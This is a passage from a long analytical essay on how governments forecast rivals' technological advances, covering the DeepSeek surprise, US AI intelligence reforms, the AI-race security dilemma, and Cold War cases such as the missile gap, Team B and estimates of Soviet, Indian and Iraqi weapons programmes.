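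The hindsight objection is much weaker from late 2024. A month before Nvidia's shares fell, an engineer with enough chips could download V3, test it, and read how DeepSeek had trained it, so nobody had to infer the company's progress from office leases. The defenders of Pearl Harbor had no comparable way to check their suspicions. The complaint that warnings went unused is therefore strong for the last two months before the shock but rather weak for 2023.

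DeepSeek is also an easy test because it wanted people to use its models. A state that trained a model for its armed forces would not publish the weights or a technical report. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, a security company, told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the capability gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Huawei is a somewhat harder test because it launched its phone without explaining where the chip came from, but anyone could buy the phone and open it. Neither episode is evidence that careful reading would reveal a covert project.

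Following open work might still help a little, because it gives an agency the baseline it needs to tell when something has disappeared. An analyst who had followed DeepSeek's papers and staff for two years would notice if the papers stopped and the staff dropped out of public view, which someone who first heard of the company in January 2025 would miss.

Chinese analysts face a similar problem. OpenAI described GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in a 2020 paper, yet Chinese technology companies still scrambled to respond when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. American companies also promote their plans to investors and customers almost daily, which creates a lot of noise. Chinese analysts cannot download the strongest American models, so even if they paid more attention, they would have to take more on trust than their American counterparts.

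### Proposed remedies

The Cipher Brief's article blames the agencies' priorities. Most of their collection and analysis still concerns traditional security threats, and a commercial AI company in Hangzhou did not look like one. The article proposes turning a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would produce analysis from all sources, plan collection and deal with private companies for all the agencies. Someone would then have clear responsibility for the next DeepSeek. Betts's work is a reason not to expect too much, because a new centre would still compete for the same few leaders' time.

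The article also proposes regular *net assessments*, a Pentagon term for studies that compare one's own strengths with a rival's. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, would use outside experts to judge which new technologies will matter most, and would brief Congress and the public every year. These reports would partly answer Zegart's complaint that spy agencies study only foreigners. If they gave figures, others could check them later, and an agency that had written "12 to 18 months" in 2024 would have had to explain that estimate in 2025.

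American intelligence officers also find it hard to call an American engineer, because their agencies treat such contact as a form of foreign intelligence collection and require approvals first. The Cipher Brief article proposes loosening these rules so that regular, mostly unclassified conversations become normal. The rules exist partly to stop the agencies from collecting information on Americans, and the article gives little detail on how to keep that protection.

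Fist thinks the government's main shortage is of people who can judge the evidence. He points out that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek relied on the company's own description of its models, because nobody in government had an independent analysis ready. He wants a permanent team, perhaps at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that can hire quickly and pay fairly well. The team would:

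- predict what unreleased models can do, using research papers, code and indirect signs;
- interpret the specifications of foreign chips;
- combine what the intelligence agencies know with what American developers know;
- forecast the consequences for security, above all in cyberattack and biology.

This is the proposal that best fits the DeepSeek case. The weights were public in December 2024, but a quick, trustworthy judgement of them was missing. The team would have to include people who have worked on frontier models, and as Fist says, those people are often in their twenties and almost all outside government.

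Langan Riekhof and Lin propose *red teaming* in which scientists and engineers ask what they would do under the rival's constraints. Before DeepSeek, that could have meant asking a few good American engineers to train the best model they could on the chips that export controls still allowed China to buy. The technical report for DeepSeek's V3 model put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, so even a much less efficient attempt would have been cheap by Pentagon standards. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want official reviews of surprises to ask why leaders ignored warnings and made no plans, because policymakers escape blame when a review looks only for failures of warning.

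### What Washington has put in place

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) was the first general American policy on AI and national security. It was issued in October 2024, two months before DeepSeek released V3, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives its length as nearly 40 pages. According to National Law Review, the memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the lead on guidance for testing AI. On intelligence, it dealt mainly with rivals' actions against American AI companies, such as theft.

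In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced that memorandum. The new order directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise the collection and analysis of foreign AI at every level, from chips and data centres to models, applications and government policy. These are almost exactly the areas critics said the agencies had neglected. Most of the order's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but this one has none, and the public text contains no instruction to compare American and foreign models regularly. A classified annex may go further.

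The same order could ease the shortage of expertise. It directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to recruit AI specialists, and to set up a reserve of outside experts. Agencies must buy advanced models faster so that their staff have tools as good as the public's. They must also form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI, partly by sharing intelligence about threats. These partnerships, like the CIA's reported briefings for technology companies, emphasize what the government can tell companies, whereas most critics concluded from DeepSeek that officials needed to learn from engineers.

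Fist's technical team exists in some form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the former AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the job of assessing American and rival AI systems and the state of international competition. It has since published tests of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for the center to check such models for hidden back doors and Chinese state propaganda. Finding these dangers to users is different work from estimating how far China has come.

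In the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its tasks include forecasting the path of advanced AI, including AGI, and assessing how rivals are pursuing it. A report to Congress is due in January 2027. According to The Cipher Brief, the act also bans the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

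In August 2025, however, the Director of National Intelligence closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasts. The Cipher Brief's article had recommended expanding this kind of work.

The agencies' public writing shows little sign of closer study. In its 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community says that other powers' "robust progress" in AI is challenging American advantages, and that China is driving adoption at scale with its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The passage on AI names no Chinese company or model, and its judgement of Beijing's aims has hardly changed since 2025. Public assessments are short and cautious by design, so they don't show how much attention the subject gets in classified work.

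### Whether AI tools can supply the attention

If the weak point is attention, AI might help. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using language models to generate scenarios, run wargames repeatedly and look for common themes, all in minutes. A model can also read every Chinese technical paper on the day it appears, which no group of analysts could do.

Brenner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI tools will improve planning and short-term forecasts but will not end strategic surprise. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency who later ran American counterintelligence policy, first points to a lack of reliable data. North Korea is hard to spy on however good the software is, secrecy rules keep agencies from pooling what they have, and rivals will use AI to produce false information in bulk.

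Brenner (2026) also distrusts predictions that rest on the past. *Myth of the AI Oracle* recalls that in 1962 a political disagreement kept American spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same error. This is the weaker part of his case, since human analysts made the mistake. A language model will also produce many unprecedented scenarios if asked, though somebody still has to decide which ones deserve money and time.

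Brenner's argument about closed minds is harder to answer. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Brenner cites a paradox described by Michael Handel, a historian of surprise: the riskier a move looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Better software does not remove the paradox, because the attacker can still count on the victim's disbelief.

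Unlike the weather, governments also react to forecasts. If Washington predicts a Chinese move and prepares for it, Beijing may do something else. Brenner expects different agencies' AI systems to disagree, much as analysts do. He thinks surprise would become more likely if the systems all agreed, presumably because nobody would prepare for the alternative.

Today's tools would probably help a good deal in a case like DeepSeek. Within hours, they could have translated the founder's interview, summarised V3's technical report and compared the model's cost with the trend. An analyst would still have had to get the result to a new president's staff in the week of the inauguration and persuade them that a hedge fund's side project mattered.

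## The case against assuming the worst

Planning on surprise and making better use of warnings are both ways to avoid missing a rival's real advance. Other writers worry more about false alarms, because they think a government that prepares for the worst can help bring it about.

For much of the Cold War, American estimators saw little harm in guessing high. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they believed underestimating the Soviet Union could bring disaster, while overestimating it would bring only "over insurance". He thinks they were wrong to treat Soviet forces as a fixed quantity, because Soviet leaders were watching American forces and adjusting their own plans. A high American estimate could lead to more American missiles, which gave Moscow a reason to build more too.

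### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the *security dilemma*, in 1978. It can arise even between states that do not want war. The steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state cannot tell whether the new forces are for defence or attack, so it assumes attack and arms itself. The first state then takes this response as proof that it was right to worry.

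*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, applies the idea to AI. Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see progress that consists of data and private code. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical.

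Suppose Washington suspects that China has a covert project. It funds a crash programme, tells American companies to stop publishing, and moves their best researchers to guarded sites. Chinese analysts notice that the papers have stopped and the scientists have gone quiet, and they advise Beijing to speed up its work and hide it. American agencies then report guarded data centres and missing scientists in China. A frightened rival that is behind would produce the same signs as one with a hidden lead, but an analyst would normally count them as evidence of the lead.

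The cycle could also start in Beijing. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, said in the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing was in the United States or run by American companies, compared with about 15 percent for China. The strongest American models stay internal for a time, so Chinese planners have to guess what that computing has produced. Some Americans have also openly urged the country to seek superiority. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended, as its top priority, a programme like the Manhattan Project aimed at AGI.

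AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that Beijing would rationally see an American project to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, as a threat to China's survival. Such a system might use cyberattacks to disable China's nuclear weapons, and Chinese strategists regard mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability. The argument comes from Western writers, who are mostly reasoning about what Beijing ought to think.

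Chinese public statements are milder. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He was complaining about exclusion more than about a secret weapon. After DeepSeek's success, the state newspaper China Daily celebrated a "historic moment" for Chinese models, according to Froman (2025) in *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations. How Chinese planners interpret unreleased American models remains largely guesswork.

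Kreps concludes that if uncertainty is the danger, a fast race to AGI may be safer than a slow one, provided rivals can see enough of each other's test results and computing to form realistic expectations. But a government that fears a hidden rival is likely to close its laboratories to outsiders, and Kreps concedes that a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

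In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the American public but not President Eisenhower. Ryan and Keeley report in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that his aide Andrew Goodpaster remembered him saying he had been worrying about such a launch for three years or more. In 1958 the US government created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress put new money into science education. Few people would now call these a waste, so even an exaggerated alarm can lead to useful spending.

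The alarm over Sputnik made the intelligence estimates less accurate. Before the launch, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have its first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they brought the date forward by about two years and warned of up to 500 missiles by mid-1961. The secretary of defense told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed gap was between the missiles America planned to build and those that analysts thought the Soviet Union would build.

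By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their projections. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, set them beside the numbers of launchers that analysts established later:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Agencies' joint projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
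| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

American analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviet armed forces would deploy their first ICBM widely. The assumption was reasonable, since Soviet engineers kept testing the rocket, but Moscow had decided to build only a handful and wait for a better model. The rocket was huge and hard to handle, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long.

American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) reports that the estimators concluded that a lack of firm evidence of missile deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. This was logically correct, but the lack of evidence should still have counted as some evidence against deployment. The CIA's missile analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such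 an effort. In 1960 a joint working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the already known test range.

Air Force intelligence could interpret almost any evidence as confirming its fears. When Soviet missile tests paused in 1958 and 1959, it concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, also estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

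Better evidence ended the argument in 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax, and that summer new satellite photographs showed how few launch sites there were. In September the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still somewhat high. The Air Force had predicted in June that the Soviet Union would have 1,150 launchers by mid-1965, but it had only 209 by then.

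Several people had benefited from the alarm. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of mass-producing missiles and got credit for a force he did not have. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, could use the alarm to argue for more of them. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, consistently gave the lowest and most accurate figures, so bureaucratic interests can also lead to accurate estimates. Senators including Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy took up the Air Force's case, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) judges that the scare influenced the very close presidential election that Kennedy won in 1960. Kennedy may have believed the claims, as Day's *Of myths and missiles* points out that satellites did not definitively disprove them until a year after the election.

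In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the building of missile submarines and to double the production capacity for Minuteman, the newest American ICBM. The United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 ICBMs. Eisenhower had started these programmes, so the scare explains only part of the total. The search for Soviet missiles also did harm. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later.

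The Soviet Union then built nearly as many missiles as the alarmists had feared. It had 858 ICBM launchers by mid-1969 and 1,371 a year later. Garthoff thinks Moscow wanted equal standing with the United States, which had far more missiles in the mid-1960s, and a deterrent that could survive an attack. If he is right, the false alarm over the missile gap contributed to the Soviet buildup. But Penkovsky had warned, even as he debunked the gap, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and nobody can show how many it would have built if the American force had been smaller.

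### The outsiders of 1976

American agencies largely failed to foresee that build-up. In 1964 they projected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, at most about half the real number. The forecasts stayed too low for years, and by the mid-1970s critics were accusing the CIA of complacency. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outsiders re-examine the evidence.

The panel, known as Team B, began with a one-sided question. Its mandate, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than officially estimated. The organisers chose members who already believed this. The members accused the CIA of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that foreign leaders reason as one's own would. American officials saw nuclear war as mutual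 suicide and supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B concluded that Moscow believed it could fight and win such a war, wanted superiority in every kind of force, and might pose its greatest near-term threat between about 1980 and 1983.

Garthoff finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, and that its corrections of the official figures always made the danger look greater. Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It predicted a mobile missile defence system that the Soviet Union never fielded. It saw no sign that the civilian economy would restrain Soviet arms spending, though Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of that spending. It also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which fed American fears of a "window of vulnerability" to a first strike. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that even a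 Soviet force capable of such a strike probably could not have produced political gains, because the result of an attack would have been too uncertain.

One of Team B's judgements repeated the missile-gap reasoning in a more extreme form. American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B considered this ominous. Analysts who treat a lack of evidence as a sign of danger cannot be reassured by any observation. American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002.

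Team B was right about some of the CIA's weaknesses. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft CIA staff review, called Team B's view of Soviet aims "asserted, not documented" but agreed that the agency's analysts had been mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Analysts in the 1960s had expected Moscow to be satisfied with rough equality, and had paid too little attention to Soviet military writing that might have corrected them. The National Institute for Public Policy, which defends the Team B exercise, says that some of these faults persist in estimates of America's adversaries today. Still, Team B replaced one assumption about Soviet motives with another without testing either.

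The Team B exercise had little direct effect on the official estimates, according to Garthoff, but someone quickly leaked its conclusions to the press, and they strengthened the Air Force's position in later disputes. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes the exercise as the point when estimates of Soviet forces swung from too low to too high. Garthoff wishes there had been a more imaginative "Team C". Ten years after Team B warned of a Soviet bid for dominance, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

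### Today's versions of the argument

Writers who apply this history to AI argue mainly that racing on worst-case assumptions makes AI less safe, wastes money and closes off agreements.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offered evidence in 2025 that competition was already reducing safety margins. The published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if rivals did so. Outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Some of the change came from more efficient testing, but Brundage noted that companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found. His examples come from competition among American companies, so they don't show how much fear of China adds to the risk. A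 government programme might also weaken safety in another way, because secrecy would keep most outside researchers from checking the work.

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Washington has adopted a wartime footing for a contest with no end point. It says that American companies plan to spend more than $500 billion a year on AI capital investment, yet China's models are only two or three months behind. It argues that the economic gains will go to whoever uses AI most widely, and that armies need tested models suited to their tasks more than they need the newest one. But much of the $500 billion is private investment meant to win customers, and companies would probably spend most of it even if China had no AI industry. The article's argument is stronger against public subsidies and a state crash programme.

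The argument about agreements depends on what each side wants. AI Frontiers describes the superintelligence race as a *trust dilemma*, in which both governments would rather hold back together but will race if they expect the other to. Some invented numbers show how this works. Say that mutual restraint is worth 4 points to each side, racing while the other holds back is worth 3, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A government that gives its rival a probability *q* of holding back should do the same if

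4q > 3q + 2(1 − q)

which means that *q* must be above two thirds. A government that assumes the worst sets *q* at zero and races, and its rival, reasoning the same way, races too. Both end up with 2 points when they could have had 4. Inspections or good intelligence could raise *q*, and they would not have to be perfect to do it.

But the result changes if racing alone is worth 5 points instead of 3. Restraint is then never the better choice, however trustworthy the rival, and better intelligence about its intentions does not help. AI Frontiers argues that the lower value is realistic because the winner might lose control of its system or provoke an attack. Those who want to race think the prize is larger or the risks smaller. Kahl is gloomier, and says that even someone who believes the race is a self-fulfilling disaster would find it very hard to stop, because both governments and the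 richest companies in the world have strong reasons to compete.

Critics can point to the reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 as a recent example. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", and some concluded within days that American export controls had failed. Froman reports the view that this was an overreaction, since DeepSeek might have used more computing and money than it admitted. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it was too early to loosen the controls, and said the full facts might justify tightening them. The episode is a reason to avoid quick conclusions either way. The alarm was also much smaller than the one over Sputnik in 1957, and American share prices partly recovered the same week.

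### When overbuilding is the safer mistake

The natural reply is that underestimating a decisive technology is the worse error, because a country that does so might never recover. Overbuilding wastes money on data centres, most of which can be used for something else. This reply holds only if several assumptions are true.

For the worst case to hold, a temporary lead would have to bring a lasting advantage. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let any country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker also could never fully test its plan. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations took DeepSeek's ability to build on earlier models as a sign that being first may matter little for the current generation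 of models. However, AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one, and past models are a poor guide to whether that will happen.

The extra effort would also have to preserve the lead. If a rival can copy the methods or steal the model weights, building faster may mainly help the rival.

Finally, the effort must not create too much of the danger it is meant to prevent. Unlike ordinary insurance, which doesn't normally make the insured event more likely, an American crash programme could prompt a rival to start its own. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will start a secret crash project, and that an American programme would halve the damage from it. If news of the American programme raises the chance to 20 percent, the expected damage is unchanged despite the money spent. The programme also brings other risks, such as an accident in a rushed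 laboratory or sabotage by a rival that has misjudged the programme's progress.

The Cold War record does not settle whether it is worse to overestimate a rival or to underestimate one. US intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missiles before 1961 and underestimated them for most of the following decade, and neither mistake ended in defeat. The underestimates did limited harm partly because the United States already had a large force, some of it built in response to the earlier overestimates. This is probably the best historical evidence for assuming the worst, although the same force may have encouraged the Soviet build-up.

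### Where the three views part

People who plan on surprise, people who blame unused warnings and people who fear false alarms could agree on many precautions. They disagree about facts that nobody has yet established:

- How likely is it that an agency would detect a real hidden lead in time to respond?
- When useful evidence does arrive, how often do leaders understand and act on it?
- How long would a lead in AI last, and what could a country do with it that its rivals could not undo?
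- How strongly do Washington and Beijing react to each other's projects, and how much of each effort would go ahead regardless?

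## How well agencies have judged secret weapons programmes

The three views differ partly over how good intelligence agencies are at finding what a rival hides. Nobody can measure that for AI yet, but historians can compare decades of declassified estimates of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes with what those programmes turned out to be.

### Attempts to keep score

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined, for each country they studied, whether American agencies had overestimated its nuclear progress, underestimated it or got it about right. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their study, covered 16 of the 25 states that scholars think tried to build nuclear weapons. (The journal version, "Misestimation", followed in 2014.) Overestimates were much more common than either of the other results. According to Koch's magazine profile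 of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, the agencies overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

Montgomery and Mount blame policy first, and the agencies' culture and organisation second. In the 1990s, when the United States was negotiating with North Korea, American analysts expected it to make a few plutonium bombs. After relations worsened in the 2000s, they also began warning of a secret uranium enrichment programme. In 2010 Montgomery doubted that warning and thought it had followed the change in policy. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that its engineers said had 2,000 centrifuges. American analysts may have exaggerated the programme's progress in 2002, but they were right that North Korea was interested in enrichment. An estimate can therefore be correct even if it suits the government, and a count of overestimates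 can change as new evidence appears.

Alexander Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He reported in Good Authority that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards the exaggerations about Iraq as a major exception.

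Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Suppose an agency writes 20 reports on a country, and 19 are dull and correct while one is badly wrong. If each report is scored separately, the agency is right 95 percent of the time. Someone who gives the agency a single grade for its work on that country may well remember the bad report and record a failure.

Miller (2021) scored individual judgements too, but only those about whether a country intended to seek nuclear weapons. He found that close to 80 percent of the testable American judgements from 1957 to 1966 were correct. Accuracy improved greatly over that period. According to his *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, predictions that a country would move towards the bomb were right 44 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 84 percent of the time from 1960 on. Of the forecasts Miller coded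 as certain, six out of 14 came true in the early estimates and 29 out of 31 in the later ones.

Miller thinks the agencies improved because they learned from their early mistakes. Much of the improvement came in judgements of friendly countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which analysts had wrongly expected to seek the bomb. American spy satellites, which began flying in 1959 and 1960, were mostly aimed at other places, so better collection seems a weaker explanation. The role of friendly countries also limits what the result can prove, because learning that Sweden will probably not build the bomb is much easier than finding a laboratory that Moscow wants to hide. About a fifth of all the judgements were too vague for Miller to score.

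### The Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, sent President Truman an estimate of the Soviet atomic project. He gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have finished a bomb (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*), and mid-1953 as the most probable date (copy held by the National Security Archive).

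The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible and nearly four years before mid-1953, the date it had thought most probable. (Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the same memorandum as evidence of an error of at least five years, which overstates it.) According to a CIA history, the agency's projections had become more precise but less accurate. In 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they were "almost certain" that there would be none before 1951. They last repeated the mid-1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

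American leaders outside the agency made worse predictions. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought it would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

Hillenkoetter wrote that it was still impossible to determine the Soviet project's exact status, so his analysts projected its timetable from American, British and Canadian experience. They had also heard that slow progress was worrying the Soviet leadership in mid-1947. This may well have been true, but two years was long enough for progress to speed up. The analysts also did not know how much Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb, so its makers could avoid many of the dead ends that a Western timetable allowed for.

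Soviet atomic work began at about the same time as the American effort, according to a RAND study described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. The study was based largely on Soviet scientific journals, so some of the evidence was public. Many Americans believed that the work had started only after the war. An analyst who assumed a 1945 start would have predicted the bomb too late, even if the rest of the calculation was right.

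Analysts also tried to estimate Soviet output from the supply of uranium, much as they might now estimate a rival's AI progress from its supply of chips. In one memorandum, the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson explained a projection of the Soviet stockpile in 1957 based on 2,500 tons of uranium metal. The projection assumed that Soviet reactors would get twice as much plutonium out of the metal as American ones had been getting. If they did not, Arneson wrote, the maximum stockpile should be cut by as much as half, so the projection could be up to double the true maximum even if the uranium figure was right.

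The error bars, though wide, were still too narrow, since even "remotely possible" turned out to be too cautious. Officials today also seem to be overconfident. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected 60,000 judgements from about 1,900 officials of NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 60 percent of the time.

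American intelligence did much better at detecting the test once it had happened. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes an interim monitoring network that had been operating routinely only since that spring. Its backers wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", although analysts did not expect a test soon. On 9 September, 11 days after the explosion, Hillenkoetter reported abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific to Truman and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as his first hypothesis.

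### The Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. From 1973 much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed vaccines and other medical products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

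American agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty banning biological weapons, and from the 1980s the US government said so publicly, but they knew little about how large the effort was or how it was organised. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts suspected the military site, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, found the meat story plausible. Meselson and his colleagues could not visit the city until the early 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

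In the same period Washington probably raised a false alarm. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia, based partly on yellow spots found on leaves. Meselson and other scientists later showed that the spots were mostly bee droppings, though a few former officials still defend the charge. If the scientists are right, the US government publicly accused Moscow of an attack that never happened, at a time when it knew little about the Soviet Union's huge secret weapons programme.

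Western agencies' understanding of the Soviet biological weapons programme changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, the part of the programme in which he had headed a Leningrad institute. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Analysts struggled mainly because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a satellite photograph cannot show which. The United States had also given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value. That probably made it harder for analysts to believe that Soviet leaders would break a treaty to build a huge arsenal of such weapons.

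Moscow made the reverse mistake. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991 and finding no sign of a programme.

### India's two surprises

India surprised American intelligence with a nuclear explosion in 1974, and again in 1998. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* traces the first failure through declassified documents. In August 1972, American agencies put the chance of an Indian test in the next several years at roughly even, and correctly predicted that India would call it a peaceful explosion. They then paid less attention to the question. British analysts had told ministers in 1969 to expect six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full underground one, though they added that India could prepare a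 mere demonstration in secret. Neither country's analysts gave warning of the May 1974 test.

The American agencies' own review found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports pointing to an Indian nuclear test. Collectors generally assumed that "the other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence. British and American analysts had also assumed that India would not use a Canadian-supplied reactor for a purpose Canada had not agreed to, even though India had said openly that it thought a peaceful explosion was allowed.

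After India's nuclear test in 1974, the American agencies went from underestimating its weapons programme to overestimating it. That October they judged that India would more likely than not build weapons and might already have started, but India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989. Bollfrass attributes the overestimate partly to embarrassment at missing the test, which fits McClelland's suspicion that agencies lower their thresholds after a public failure.

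In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokhran site. The US ambassador confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and India held off. But Indian engineers had learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place before morning. India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. The US government learned of the first tests from India's public announcement.

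The Bharatiya Janata Party had given one very public clue in its election manifesto, which promised to reconsider nuclear policy and bring nuclear weapons into service. The party took office that March. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that American intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the new government would reason as they did and conclude that sanctions would hurt India more than tests would help it. The manifesto did not give a date for a test, but taking it seriously might have led the agencies to watch Pokhran more closely.

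India's 1998 nuclear tests are better classed as a surprise about intent and timing than as one about a new capability, which is how Langan Riekhof and Lin list them. American analysts had known since 1974 that India could explode a nuclear device.

### Iraq in 2002

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction in defiance of the United Nations. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States invaded five months later. American-led search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and abandoned its other programmes by the mid-1990s. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein had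 hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

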